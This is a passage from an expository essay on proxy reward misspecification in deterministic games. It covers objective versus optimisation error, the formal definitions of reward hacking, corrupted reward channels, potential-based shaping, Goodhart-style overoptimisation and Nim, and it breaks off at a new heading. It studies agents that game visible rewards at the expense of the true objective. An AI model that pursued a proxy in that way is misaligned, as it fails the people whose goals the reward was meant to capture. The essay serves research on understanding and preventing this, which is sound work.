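# Why perfect optimisation of a visible reward can miss the objective that decides a deterministic game

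## Four ways to lose a game in which everything is visible

Proxy misspecification occurs when the best way for an agent to maximise its score is not a best way to achieve the result that counts. Researchers meet it most often in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Other problems usually accompany it there, such as a noisy environment, a program that sees only part of that environment, and training that ends before the program has mastered even the score.

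A board game can remove those complications. Suppose that chance plays no part, both players see the whole position and know all the rules, and one of them collects visible points without a mistake. That player can still lose, because points need not decide the winner. The player optimised points perfectly but did not optimise for winning at all, so the loss seems paradoxical only if we say "perfect optimisation" without saying what was optimised.

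### Rewards, policies and working backwards

In a deterministic sequential game, players move one after another, and chance does not affect the result of any move. The game is fully observable if each player sees everything about the current position that affects how play can continue. A policy is a rule that gives a player's move in every position, including positions the player never expects to reach.

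Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set out the usual formal vocabulary in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A reward is a number attached to each step of play. The return is the sum of those numbers over a whole play, sometimes with later rewards counting for less, and the value of a policy is its average return. If the game has no chance and neither player randomises, the two players' policies determine a single line of play, and the value is that line's return.

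The latent objective is the outcome that counts, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, whether or not the agent receives any reward for it. The proxy reward is the visible score that the agent maximises instead. The objective is latent because it is missing from the agent's reward, even if the rule that decides the winner is printed in the rulebook.

The two rewards usually correspond to two parties. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates a designer, who has the goal, from a learning agent, which receives a signal meant to reflect that goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis made the same distinction in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) and remarked that people seldom ask whether the agent's goals should be the same as the designer's.

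Backward induction is the method for playing such a game perfectly. Start with the final positions and write the result on each. Step back one move. Wherever the agent is to move, it picks the move that leads to the highest number, and the position takes over that number; wherever the opponent is to move, the position takes over the lowest. In symbols, with $W(s)$ for the worth of position $s$ and $s_m$ for the position after move $m$:

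$$W(s) = \max_m W(s_m) \ \text{(agent to move)}, \qquad W(s) = \min_m W(s_m) \ \text{(opponent to move)}.$$

A solver is a program that repeats this step until the opening position has a number. For any finite game of this kind, it determines what each side can force and gives a best move in every position, including positions that two perfect players would never reach.

The procedure requires a number for each final position, and it runs the same way whatever those numbers are. If they represent wins and losses, it produces a player that wins whenever a win is available, but if they represent points, the player maximises points just as flawlessly.

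### Four causes and the cure for each

Objective error is the loss on the latent objective that remains when the agent optimises its proxy perfectly. Deeper search and longer training cannot remove it, because they only bring the agent closer to the policy that is optimal for the proxy but loses the game. The fix is to change the reward so that it tracks what decides the game.

An agent can also have a suitable reward but be bad at maximising it. This is optimisation error, and the usual remedies are more search, more training or a better algorithm. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They earned a reward for success and a bonus for relieving built-in "needs" that grew over time, and some of them had an extra action that reset the needs without penalty. The task was learned in 2 of 80 training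 runs with that action, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

The reward's best policy solves the task. An episode that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, whereas on each of 200 sampled layouts Metoyer found a route to the goal that earns at least 1.46. If success is the latent objective, the objective error on those layouts is zero and the whole loss comes from the learner. Metoyer ran this check after the experiments, and it assumes a view of the full grid, while the agents saw only a seven-by-seven window. The window alone can't explain the loss, because agents with the same window and no reset action mostly succeeded.

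State aliasing is the mistake of treating two different positions as one because the agent's description leaves out a feature that matters. In chess, a player may castle only if neither the king nor the rook involved has moved before, so two boards that look identical in a photograph can be different positions. Anyone who watched the game has the information to tell them apart, but the photograph omits it. An agent can avoid the mistake by using a fuller description, or by remembering earlier moves and working out the missing feature from them.

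How much damage this does to an agent with the right reward is visible in an experiment by Sorg and colleagues. A simulated bird looked for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. Its reward was the designer's own objective, worms eaten, and it planned with practically no limit on depth, but its description of the world omitted the worm's location unless the bird was standing on it. It ate about 0.0000086 worms per step. A bird that moved at random ate 0.0060, and one that tracked which corridors it had already checked ate 0.1153. (The worms reappeared at random places, so this was not a deterministic game, and here the sensor really did hide something. A player who sees the whole board but encodes only part of it makes the same kind of mistake.)

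Commitment error is the loss from following a fixed plan after play has left the expected path. Suppose a player finds a winning line that assumes the opponent's best reply, and writes down only the answer to that reply. The opponent blunders instead, and in the new position the prepared answer loses while a different move wins at once. Backward induction had already found the winning move, because it also values the positions that follow mistakes, but the player didn't keep that part of the solution. The player can avoid this error by recomputing from the actual position. Recomputing can't undo earlier moves, though, so where those are irrevocable some of the loss may be permanent.

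These pairings are good defaults, but they are not exclusive. In one of Metoyer's training configurations, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action restored the task in every run, so changing the reward fixed an optimisation error. Sorg and colleagues likewise improved their half-blind bird's foraging by adding a bonus for actions it had not taken recently. It then ate 0.0745 worms per step, although its picture of the world was as poor as before.

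*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that a "wrong" reward can help a learner trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that shifts probability towards choices with above-average reward. If a mediocre choice starts out more probable than the best one, training can linger near the mediocre choice for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring that choice too low helps the learner avoid this delay. The best choice still has the highest score, so objective error stays at zero while optimisation error shrinks. The proof covers only a single decision, a simplified type of policy and exact gradients, but it is enough to show that inaccuracies in a reward are not always harmful.

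### Splitting the loss in two

Regret is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy the agent uses. Let $V$ measure value on the latent objective, and on nothing else. Then

$$V(\text{best}) - V(\text{agent}) = \big[V(\text{best}) - V(\text{perfect proxy optimiser})\big] + \big[V(\text{perfect proxy optimiser}) - V(\text{agent})\big].$$

The bracket that begins with $V(\text{best})$ is objective error, and the bracket that ends with $V(\text{agent})$ is optimisation error. The equation is true by arithmetic, since it adds and subtracts the same term. It is useful because that term lets us compare both the best player and the agent with an imaginary player who maximises the agent's own reward perfectly. If the agent's reward is the latent objective, this imaginary player is a best player. In a game against an opponent, the comparison means little unless the opponent's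 policy is held fixed for all three values.

State aliasing and commitment error do not have separate brackets. The imaginary optimiser uses every relevant feature and recomputes at every move, so the optimisation bracket combines losses from weak search with losses from omitting relevant features or failing to update a plan. A large value there means that the agent falls short of the best policy for its own reward, but it does not identify the cause, which determines the remedy.

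A game small enough to solve by eye illustrates the split. The player moves left (L) or right (R) twice, and then the game ends.

| Line of play | Visible points | Win |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 5 | 0 |
| LR | 4 | 0 |
| RL | 3 | 1 |
| RR | 1 | 0 |

The perfect points maximiser works backwards from the second move. L is the better second move after either opening, scoring 5 rather than 4 after L and 3 rather than 1 after R, so this player plays LL. The best player works backwards from the win instead. Nothing wins after an opening L, but L wins after an opening R, so the best player plays RL. The results for three players are as follows.

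| Player | Line played | Objective error | Optimisation error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect points maximiser | LL | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Win-seeker who slips on the second move | RR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careless points maximiser who slips on the first move | RL | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The perfect points maximiser and the clumsy win-seeker both lose, but only the win-seeker will become a winner with practice. The points maximiser already plays perfectly for points, so it needs a different objective.

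The careless player means to collect 5 points but opens with R by mistake, then takes 3 points instead of 1 and wins. Its optimisation error is negative, because falling short on the proxy won it a game that the proxy's best policy would have lost. Training it properly would make it start to lose. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found the same pattern in trained agents, where more capable ones often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

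The values here can be negative, unlike the error terms of textbook learning theory. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) sets out the standard version, which has three terms: one for what the model cannot express, one for limited data and one for an algorithm that stops short. It measures all three on the learning objective, lists each as zero or more, and treats misspecification as a further error. Weak optimisation can only hurt performance on the learning objective, but it can either hurt or help on the latent objective.

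One overvalued line is enough to cause the whole loss. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the regret from maximising a proxy is at most the proxy's largest overestimate, plus a term that stays small as long as the proxy does not badly underestimate every good option. Dividing the points by 5 puts them on the same scale as the win. LL then scores 1 but is truly worth 0, so the overestimate is 1, which equals the regret. Correcting the scores of LR and RR to zero would not change the outcome, because LL would still have the highest score.

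For the same reason, disagreement between two rewards does not by itself mean that there is any objective error. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if some two policies exist that the rewards rank in strictly opposite orders. One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, under a proxy that counts each room as 1. The proxy puts attic plus bedroom (2) above the kitchen alone (1), while the true values are 2.5 and 3, so the pair is hackable. But the robot that maximises the proxy perfectly cleans all three rooms, and no policy is better than that. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the point in general terms: hackability leaves open whether the policy that results does well or badly. Misspecification in the sense used here requires the disagreement to reach the top of the proxy's ranking. (Where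 several policies tie for the top and differ on the latent objective, the size of the objective error depends on how the agent breaks the tie.)

A bad outcome from training on a proxy also doesn't prove that the objective was wrong. Skalse and colleagues note that some well-known cases of reward hacking are not optimal play for the proxy. Some of those agents played badly by both the proxy and the true objective, and the only way to find out how much of the loss is due to the proxy is to compute its best policy.

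### What perfect optimisation does and does not guarantee

Knowing the rules does not help an agent win if it is not rewarded for winning. The points maximiser in the two-move game can know before its first move that LL loses. But it chooses by comparing 5 points with 3, and winning is not part of that comparison, so the knowledge does not affect its choice.

An agent whose only reward is winning, and which knows the exact rules and searches every line to the end, has zero objective error because its reward is the latent objective. Its optimisation error is also zero because it maximises that reward without mistakes. It can still lose if it starts from a lost position against an opponent who plays well enough, but its regret is then zero because no policy would have done better.

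The designer's objective is guaranteed to be the best reward only for agents that can search to the end. Sorg and colleagues tested this in a version of their worm hunt in which the bird saw everything, varying how many moves ahead it could plan. Reaching a worm could require looking eight moves ahead. At a depth of eight or more, the designer's objective was the best possible reward. At intermediate depths, a bird with the added bonus for neglected actions ate more worms than one rewarded for worms alone, in some cases matching or beating a worm-rewarded bird that looked two moves further ahead. For an agent that cannot search to the end, a different reward may therefore work better, though the designer's objective is still the right measure of its performance.

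Claims in this area are often less precise than that. The independent researcher who self-published PSDG, a dice game with its own solver, writes that the failure "survives perfect optimization, perfect rule knowledge, and full observability". This is true only if the optimisation targets visible points rather than the win, and the researcher grants elsewhere that an optimiser of the true objective could in principle foresee the trap. In the project's headline result, an exact solver loses to a worse opponent for a different reason. It replays a line prepared in advance, which is a commitment error that a new reward would not fix.

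## Theorems on when a visible reward leads to the latent objective

A learner that sees only the visible reward cannot tell whether maximising it will win the game. Suppose the learner must choose between X, with a visible reward of 1, and Y, with a visible reward of 0. In one version of the game, X is worth 1 on the latent objective and Y is worth 0. In another, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 1. The learner sees the same rewards in both versions, so it behaves the same way in both.

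Always picking X gives no regret in the matched game and a regret of 1 in the reversed game. Always picking Y swaps these regrets. Picking X with probability $p$ gives a regret of $1-p$ in the matched game and $p$ in the reversed game. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin makes both regrets 1/2, which is the best guarantee available.

The argument holds only if the learner has no other evidence about the objective. A rulebook would identify the objective, and so would hearing, after a single play, whether X had won. A belief that visible rewards match the objective nine times out of ten doesn't rule out the reversed game, but it makes X the sensible choice, with an average regret of 0.1. A program that trains on points alone can't use a game's rulebook, even if its designer knows the rules.

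*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version for environments with many steps. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. Every such environment has a mirror image in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent behaves identically in both environments, so its true returns over $t$ steps in the two environments add up to $t$. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest regret any agent could suffer. With X and Y the largest regret is 1, which gives the 1/2 above.

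Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, because a theorem that allows every possible corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. Their next result, which is less obvious, assumes that the agent can move to any state and stay there, that high true rewards are common, and that at most two states are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible, and so can an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Both explore and then settle in the state they prefer, but the same observations fit an environment where that state has the lowest true reward and the least attractive state has the highest. With ten states open to corruption, the long-run regret is 0.9 per step.

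The agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them is corrupt, and the agent receives a report on both states from each. If the two reports agree that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1, those must be the true rewards, since otherwise both states would be corrupt. An agent that could observe each state's reward only from that state would still have three possibilities. In general, Everitt and colleagues show that the agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward. In a board game, the announcement of the winner could serve as the safe report if the learner receives it.

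### Bonuses that cancel out

Some visible rewards are safe even though they differ from the latent objective at almost every move. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified the standard family in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each position $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When a move leads from $s$ to $s'$, add the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

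to the original reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. This is potential-based shaping. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the bonuses over a game of $N$ moves telescope, meaning that each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_{N-1})] = \Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

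If all final positions have a potential of zero, every line of play from the opening position receives the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the bonus can't change which line is best.

In the two-move game from the previous section, only the move sequence RL wins. Let the original reward be 1 for a win, and let the potentials be deliberately unhelpful: 2 for the opening position, 5 after an opening L, 1 after an opening R, and 0 at the end.

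| Line of play | Win | Bonus on move 1 | Bonus on move 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| LR | 0 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| RL | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

An opening L earns 3 at once, but the player loses that 3 on the next move. RL still has the highest total, by exactly the value of the win.

An ordinary running score nearly has this form. Let $\Phi$ be the number of points collected so far, so that the reward for each move is the change in the score. The intermediate scores cancel as before, but the final score remains in the sum because final positions have different potentials, and it can outweigh the reward for winning. For this method to make the points harmless, the player would have to lose them all when the game ended.

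Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus without the potential-based form, there is some environment and some original reward for which every best policy under the altered reward is suboptimal under the original one. The form is therefore necessary for a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the environment, but a bonus without it can still be harmless in a particular game. Suppose a player earns 2 points for opening with R and keeps them. In the two-move game, RL then earns 3 and remains the best line. If the winning line were LL instead, the same bonus would make the player lose, because opening with R would earn 2 while winning would earn 1.

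*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how much harm a bonus can do if it is never taken back. Its example environment has a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward $M$. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent spends a very long time in the common state, so even a large $M$ adds little to its average reward per step. If the proxy gives a reward of $M/20$ at the instrumental goal, the policy that maximises average proxy reward stays there and collects $M/20$ at every step, while its true reward is −1 per step. This proxy conflates a state's reward with its value, which includes the later rewards that the state makes possible. A potential-based bonus (without discounting) could also reward the agent for arriving at the instrumental goal, but it would give nothing for staying and would be taken back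 when the agent left.

### How much disagreement is safe

Potential-based shaping keeps the full ranking of policies intact. An unhackable proxy would also be safe to improve, because it may add or remove ties between policies but never reverses a strict preference. Such proxies are almost impossible to find if the agent may choose its actions at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

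Their cleaning robot example shows why randomisation matters. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen has a true reward of 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, while the proxy reward is 1 for each. If the robot either cleans a given room or doesn't, with no randomisation, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. But suppose the robot can also clean the attic for certain and the bedroom with 10% probability. This policy has an expected proxy reward of 1.1 and an expected true reward of 1.15. Cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2, so the two rewards rank these two policies in opposite orders.

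A policy's value depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state, and a randomised policy can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Each reward has a direction in this space in which value increases fastest. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small shift raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other.

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so a slight change to a reward need not reverse anything. Skalse and colleagues use this to show that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set, provided that at least two policies in it behave differently. They start with the true reward and tilt it gradually towards a reward that reverses one of its preferences. Before two policies can change places they must tie, and stopping at the tie gives a proxy that differs from the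 true reward without contradicting it. (The proof chooses the path so that the proxy doesn't tie every policy.)

A finite deterministic game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the favourable result applies. If the latent objective is winning and the opponent's policy is fixed and deterministic, the points are unhackable exactly when no losing line of play available to the agent outscores a winning one. Zero objective error is a weaker condition, since it requires only that the top-scoring line wins.

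Skalse and colleagues also define a simplification as a proxy that merges distinctions without adding any. Winning has only two levels, so merging them gives wins and losses the same reward. A useful unhackable proxy for winning must therefore add distinctions, for example by rating some wins above others or some losing positions as closer to a win than others.

The negative result still matters for deterministic games, because learning programs usually randomise while they train. Suppose the lines LL, LR, RL and RR score 2, 1, 3 and 0, and RL is again the only win. These scores are unhackable over deterministic play. But a half-trained player that opens with R and then tosses a coin scores 1.5 on average and wins half its games. Switching to LL raises its score to 2, but it then never wins. Perfect optimisation would take the player to RL, but a change that raises its score along the way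 can lower its chance of winning.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem remains even among nearly optimal policies, but restricting attention to those policies can make it smaller. A player that plays RL 70% of the time and LL otherwise averages 2.7 points. One that plays RL 80% of the time and RR otherwise averages only 2.4, yet wins more often. The visible reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order, but every losing line scores at least 1 point less than RL, so any policy within 0.6 points of the maximum wins at least 40% of its games. Hackability is a yes-or-no property that does not measure how much true reward can be lost. Partly for this reason, Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict.

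### Leaving something out of the reward

Proxies often go wrong by omitting something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose reward depends on only $J < L$ of them. The human is better off with more of any attribute, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another.

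Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy reward ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could convert a little of it into one that the reward includes, so that state would not maximise the reward.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, the optimiser brings each to about 7.07 and leaves nothing for the other two, for a total of about 14.1. If the site started with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total can fall even though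 the reward rises throughout.

That loss is limited because the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than any chosen level of utility. Diminishing returns on each attribute and rising costs ensure this under some further technical assumptions. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. For any level of utility, optimisation then ends up below that level if the attribute's minimum is sufficiently low.

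This doesn't carry over directly to a finite board game. A win-or-lose objective has a maximum regret of 1, and the model's smooth trade-offs don't exist when a player has only three legal moves. The rules may also offer no way to turn an uncounted advantage into points. The mechanism behind the first theorem does carry over. A points maximiser gives up any amount of an uncounted advantage whenever the exchange gains it even one point.

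Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes help. If the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility. Alternatively, the human can keep revising the reward so that it counts the attributes that matter most at the time. This works only if the robot moves slowly enough between revisions and doesn't waste resources. A robot that might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere offers no guaranteed benefit, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two changes leads to the best attainable state if the robot can leave omitted attributes untouched, which the two researchers expect to be difficult in practice.

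### Why optimisation can help at first and then hurt

In the website example, true utility rises and then falls. This pattern is often called Goodhart's law, after the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the pattern with the same geometry that makes unhackable proxies rare.

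A policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. The true reward and the proxy each increase fastest in one direction in that solid. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, an optimiser that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. Eventually it reaches a face and can go no further in that direction. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

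For example, suppose the two-move game is rescored so that LL scores 5, RL scores 4 and the other two lines score 0, with RL still the only win. If the player makes a single choice among the four lines, its policy is just four probabilities. A player that starts at random wins 25% of its games. The quickest way to raise its average score is to shift probability from the two zero-scoring lines to both LL and RL. When those two lines reach zero probability, LL has a probability of about 56% and RL about 44%, so the player wins about 44% of its games. It can then gain points only by replacing RL with LL, which reduces its winning rate to zero.

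With the original scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, the chance of winning would never rise. The winning line scores 3, below the average of 3.25, so following the gradient of expected points reduces the chance of winning from the start.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They ran optimisers in grid worlds, grids with a cliff, randomly generated environments and trees. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The drop became less likely as the angle between proxy and true reward shrank.

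That percentage applies to the mix of deterministic and non-deterministic environments and random rewards that they sampled. It doesn't estimate the rate for rewards that people write. The proxy was also not necessarily good enough in the other 80.7%, because a run shows no drop if true reward climbs steadily and then stops well short of its maximum, and the objective error can still be large.

The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Let $J_1$ be a policy's proxy value, $\eta$ its list of frequencies, and $\lVert R_1\rVert$ the length of the proxy's uphill direction. Karwowski and colleagues stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

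$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour. It is highest when the optimiser moves straight uphill, and it falls as faces of the solid deflect the path. Once it drops below the threshold, continued training would lower at least one possible true reward within the angle $\theta$. If the gain per unit of change shrinks with each step, stopping at that point gives the best worst-case true reward on the path.

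In the modified two-move game, the player gains about 4.6 points per unit of change until the worthless lines disappear, and about 0.7 after that. The angle between points and winning is about 64 degrees, so the threshold is about 4.1 and training stops at the 44% peak. If the designer believed the angle was at most 5 degrees, the threshold would be about 0.4 and training would continue until the player never won.

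In the experiments, the rule always prevented the drop when it had a correct bound on the angle. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. Stopping early does not correct the objective, so in the two-move game the player that stops at the peak still loses 56% of the time, while a player rewarded for winning always wins.

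### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how precisely a designer must describe the true objective for a very capable agent to maximise that description safely. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer specifies the proxy once, before the agent learns about the environment, and the reward depends only on outcomes.

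Marklund and colleagues compare a policy chosen without any information with an agent that skilfully maximises a reward chosen without any information. The policy, which could be the output of an untrained neural network, will probably do nothing useful but also nothing terrible. The agent may rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. They assume that the agent does much worse than the policy, and they place a safety threshold between the two levels of performance. They motivate this assumption with examples, such as an untrained humanoid robot that just falls over.

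Let $V^\dagger$ be the safety threshold, and let $v$ be a number slightly above the average true reward that comes from maximising an uninformed reward. Let $p$ be the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for a given outcome could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. If the agent's performance reaches the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\big)$$

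bits of information about the true reward. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as $v$ approaches zero.

The factor $1/p$ reflects the designer's uncertainty about which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, the designer needs to name about a million safe outcomes to expect one of them to be attainable. Marklund and colleagues first prove the result for the deterministic case, in which every policy leads to a single outcome, and then treat the general case.

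The size of the bound depends heavily on the values chosen. With a threshold of 0.5, $v$ at 0.01 and $p$ at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a 300-kilobyte file. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound includes only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which may be far less than a full description. Their estimate, which they offer as an illustration, holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all conceivable ones.

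The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a reward but keeps the groups independent. Board games violate the assumptions of both versions. The rule "checkmate wins" assigns a value to an enormous number of final positions at once, and a designer can write it down without knowing which of them the agent will reach. A points maximiser that loses at chess has the wrong reward, even though the right one would not take too many bits to specify.

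Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful to an agent with limited capability. They limit the agent by penalising it for moving away from the best uninformed policies. Under this penalty, however few bits the designer may send, some proxy combined with some degree of optimisation does better than those policies. The proof requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, so that even a small hint can help to choose among them. It shows only that such a combination exists, not how to find it, and the improvement could be tiny.

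### When the true objective is not the best reward

Most of these results take the agent's ability as given, or increase it, and ask what a faulty reward will do. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg turned the question around in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). In their optimal reward problem, the designer has a particular agent with particular limits and looks for the reward that makes this agent do best on the designer's own objective. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration and $V$ measures the latent objective, averaged over the environments the agent may face, the optimal reward is

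$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} V(\text{agent given } R).$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the latent objective, the solution does at least as well as using that objective as the reward. For an agent with limited foresight it can do strictly better, as with Sorg and colleagues' foraging birds. The designer minimises the sum of the two terms in the regret decomposition, objective error and optimisation error, and accepting more of one can reduce the other by a larger amount.

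The original two-move game shows this. A full planner looks ahead to the end of the game, while a one-move planner considers only the reward for its next move and chooses L in a tie. If winning is the only reward, both openings give the one-move planner no immediate reward, so it opens with L and loses.

Potential-based shaping can fix this without creating any objective error. Let each position's potential be its value as a solver would compute it, which is 1 for the opening position, 0 after L, 1 after R and 0 at the end. Opening with L now costs 1 and opening with R costs nothing, so the one-move planner chooses R. On the next move, the winning reply pays a reward of 1 for the win and a bonus of −1, for a total of 0, while the losing reply pays −1. The planner wins without looking any further ahead. The drawback is that someone had to solve the game first to find the potentials. (Rough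 guesses leave the best policy unchanged, but they may not help a short-sighted planner to find it.)

Suppose a plainly wrong reward gives 1 for opening with R, another 1 for following R with L, and 5 for following L with L. The one-move planner compares 1 for R with 0 for L, opens with R, and then wins with L. The full planner plays LL and loses, because LL gives 5 in total and RL gives only 2.

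| Reward | One-move planner | Full planner |
|---|---|---|
| Win only | LL, loses | RL, wins |
| Win plus solver-based potentials | RL, wins | RL, wins |
| Misleading bonuses | RL, wins | LL, loses |

With the misleading bonuses, the objective error is 1 and the one-move planner's optimisation error is −1, so its regret is zero. No reward works better for this planner, and the true objective works worse. But the misleading reward works only because the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to find the 5 points. A two-move planner would win with the win-only reward and lose with the misleading bonuses.

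## Nim, Dots and Boxes, Othello and Go: scores that mislead and what decides the winner

It is easy to invent a two-move game in which the best policy for the proxy loses, but the same thing happens in Nim, which people have played for centuries. The mathematician Charles Bouton published Nim's complete solution in 1901, so we can tell exactly which moves are mistakes.

Nim starts with several heaps of objects. On each turn, a player removes one or more objects from a single heap. Whoever takes the last object wins in normal play and loses in misère play, but the rules are otherwise the same.

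### One changed rule in Nim

Suppose heaps of 1 and 2 remain. In normal play, the only winning move is to take one object from the larger heap, leaving (1, 1). The opponent has to take one object, and the player takes the last. In misère play that move loses, and the player should instead remove the whole heap of 2 so that the opponent has to take the last object.

A player rewarded for taking the last object still leaves (1, 1) in a misère game, even though it sees every heap, searches every line to the end and recomputes its plan on every turn. Its objective error is 1 and its optimisation error is 0. Its skill makes things worse, because from a winning position in normal play a perfect player can take the last object whatever the opponent does. At misère it is therefore certain to lose from that position, even to an opponent who moves at random.

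The solution of normal play uses the nim-sum. Write the heap sizes in binary and add them column by column without carrying, so that a column's total is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5,

$$011 \oplus 100 \oplus 101 = 010,$$

which is 2. The winning strategy is to leave a nim-sum of zero after every move.

This works for two reasons. If the nim-sum is zero, any move makes it non-zero, because changing a single heap changes at least one column. If the nim-sum is some other number $X$, some move restores zero. The player finds the leftmost column in which $X$ has a 1, chooses a heap $h$ with a 1 there, and reduces that heap to $h \oplus X$. The 1 in that column becomes 0 and nothing to its left changes, so the new heap is smaller and the move is legal. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the nim-sum is 2, so the player reduces the 3 to $3 \oplus 2 = 1$. The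 empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so only the player who keeps leaving zero can take the last object.

In misère Nim, the winning strategy is the same as in normal play until the normal-play move would leave only heaps of one. The player should then leave an odd number of those heaps, rather than the even number that normal play requires. In the following game, the opponent first reduces the heap of 4 to 2 and later removes the heap of 3.

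| Heaps before the player's move | Nim-sum | Best normal-play move | Best misère move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 2 | reduce 3 to 1 | reduce 3 to 1 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 6 | reduce 5 to 3 | reduce 5 to 3 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | reduce 2 to 1 | remove the 2 |

The normal and misère strategies differ only when exactly one heap has more than one object. With starting heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, this happens in 96 of the 384 possible positions, and in all 96 the normal-play move loses at misère. In the other 288, both versions have the same best moves. Someone who compared the player's openings with a misère expert's would find no mistakes. But every game from this start reaches one of the 96 positions, because each move changes only one heap, so the number of heaps with more than one object can't drop from two to zero at once.

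### Giving away two boxes

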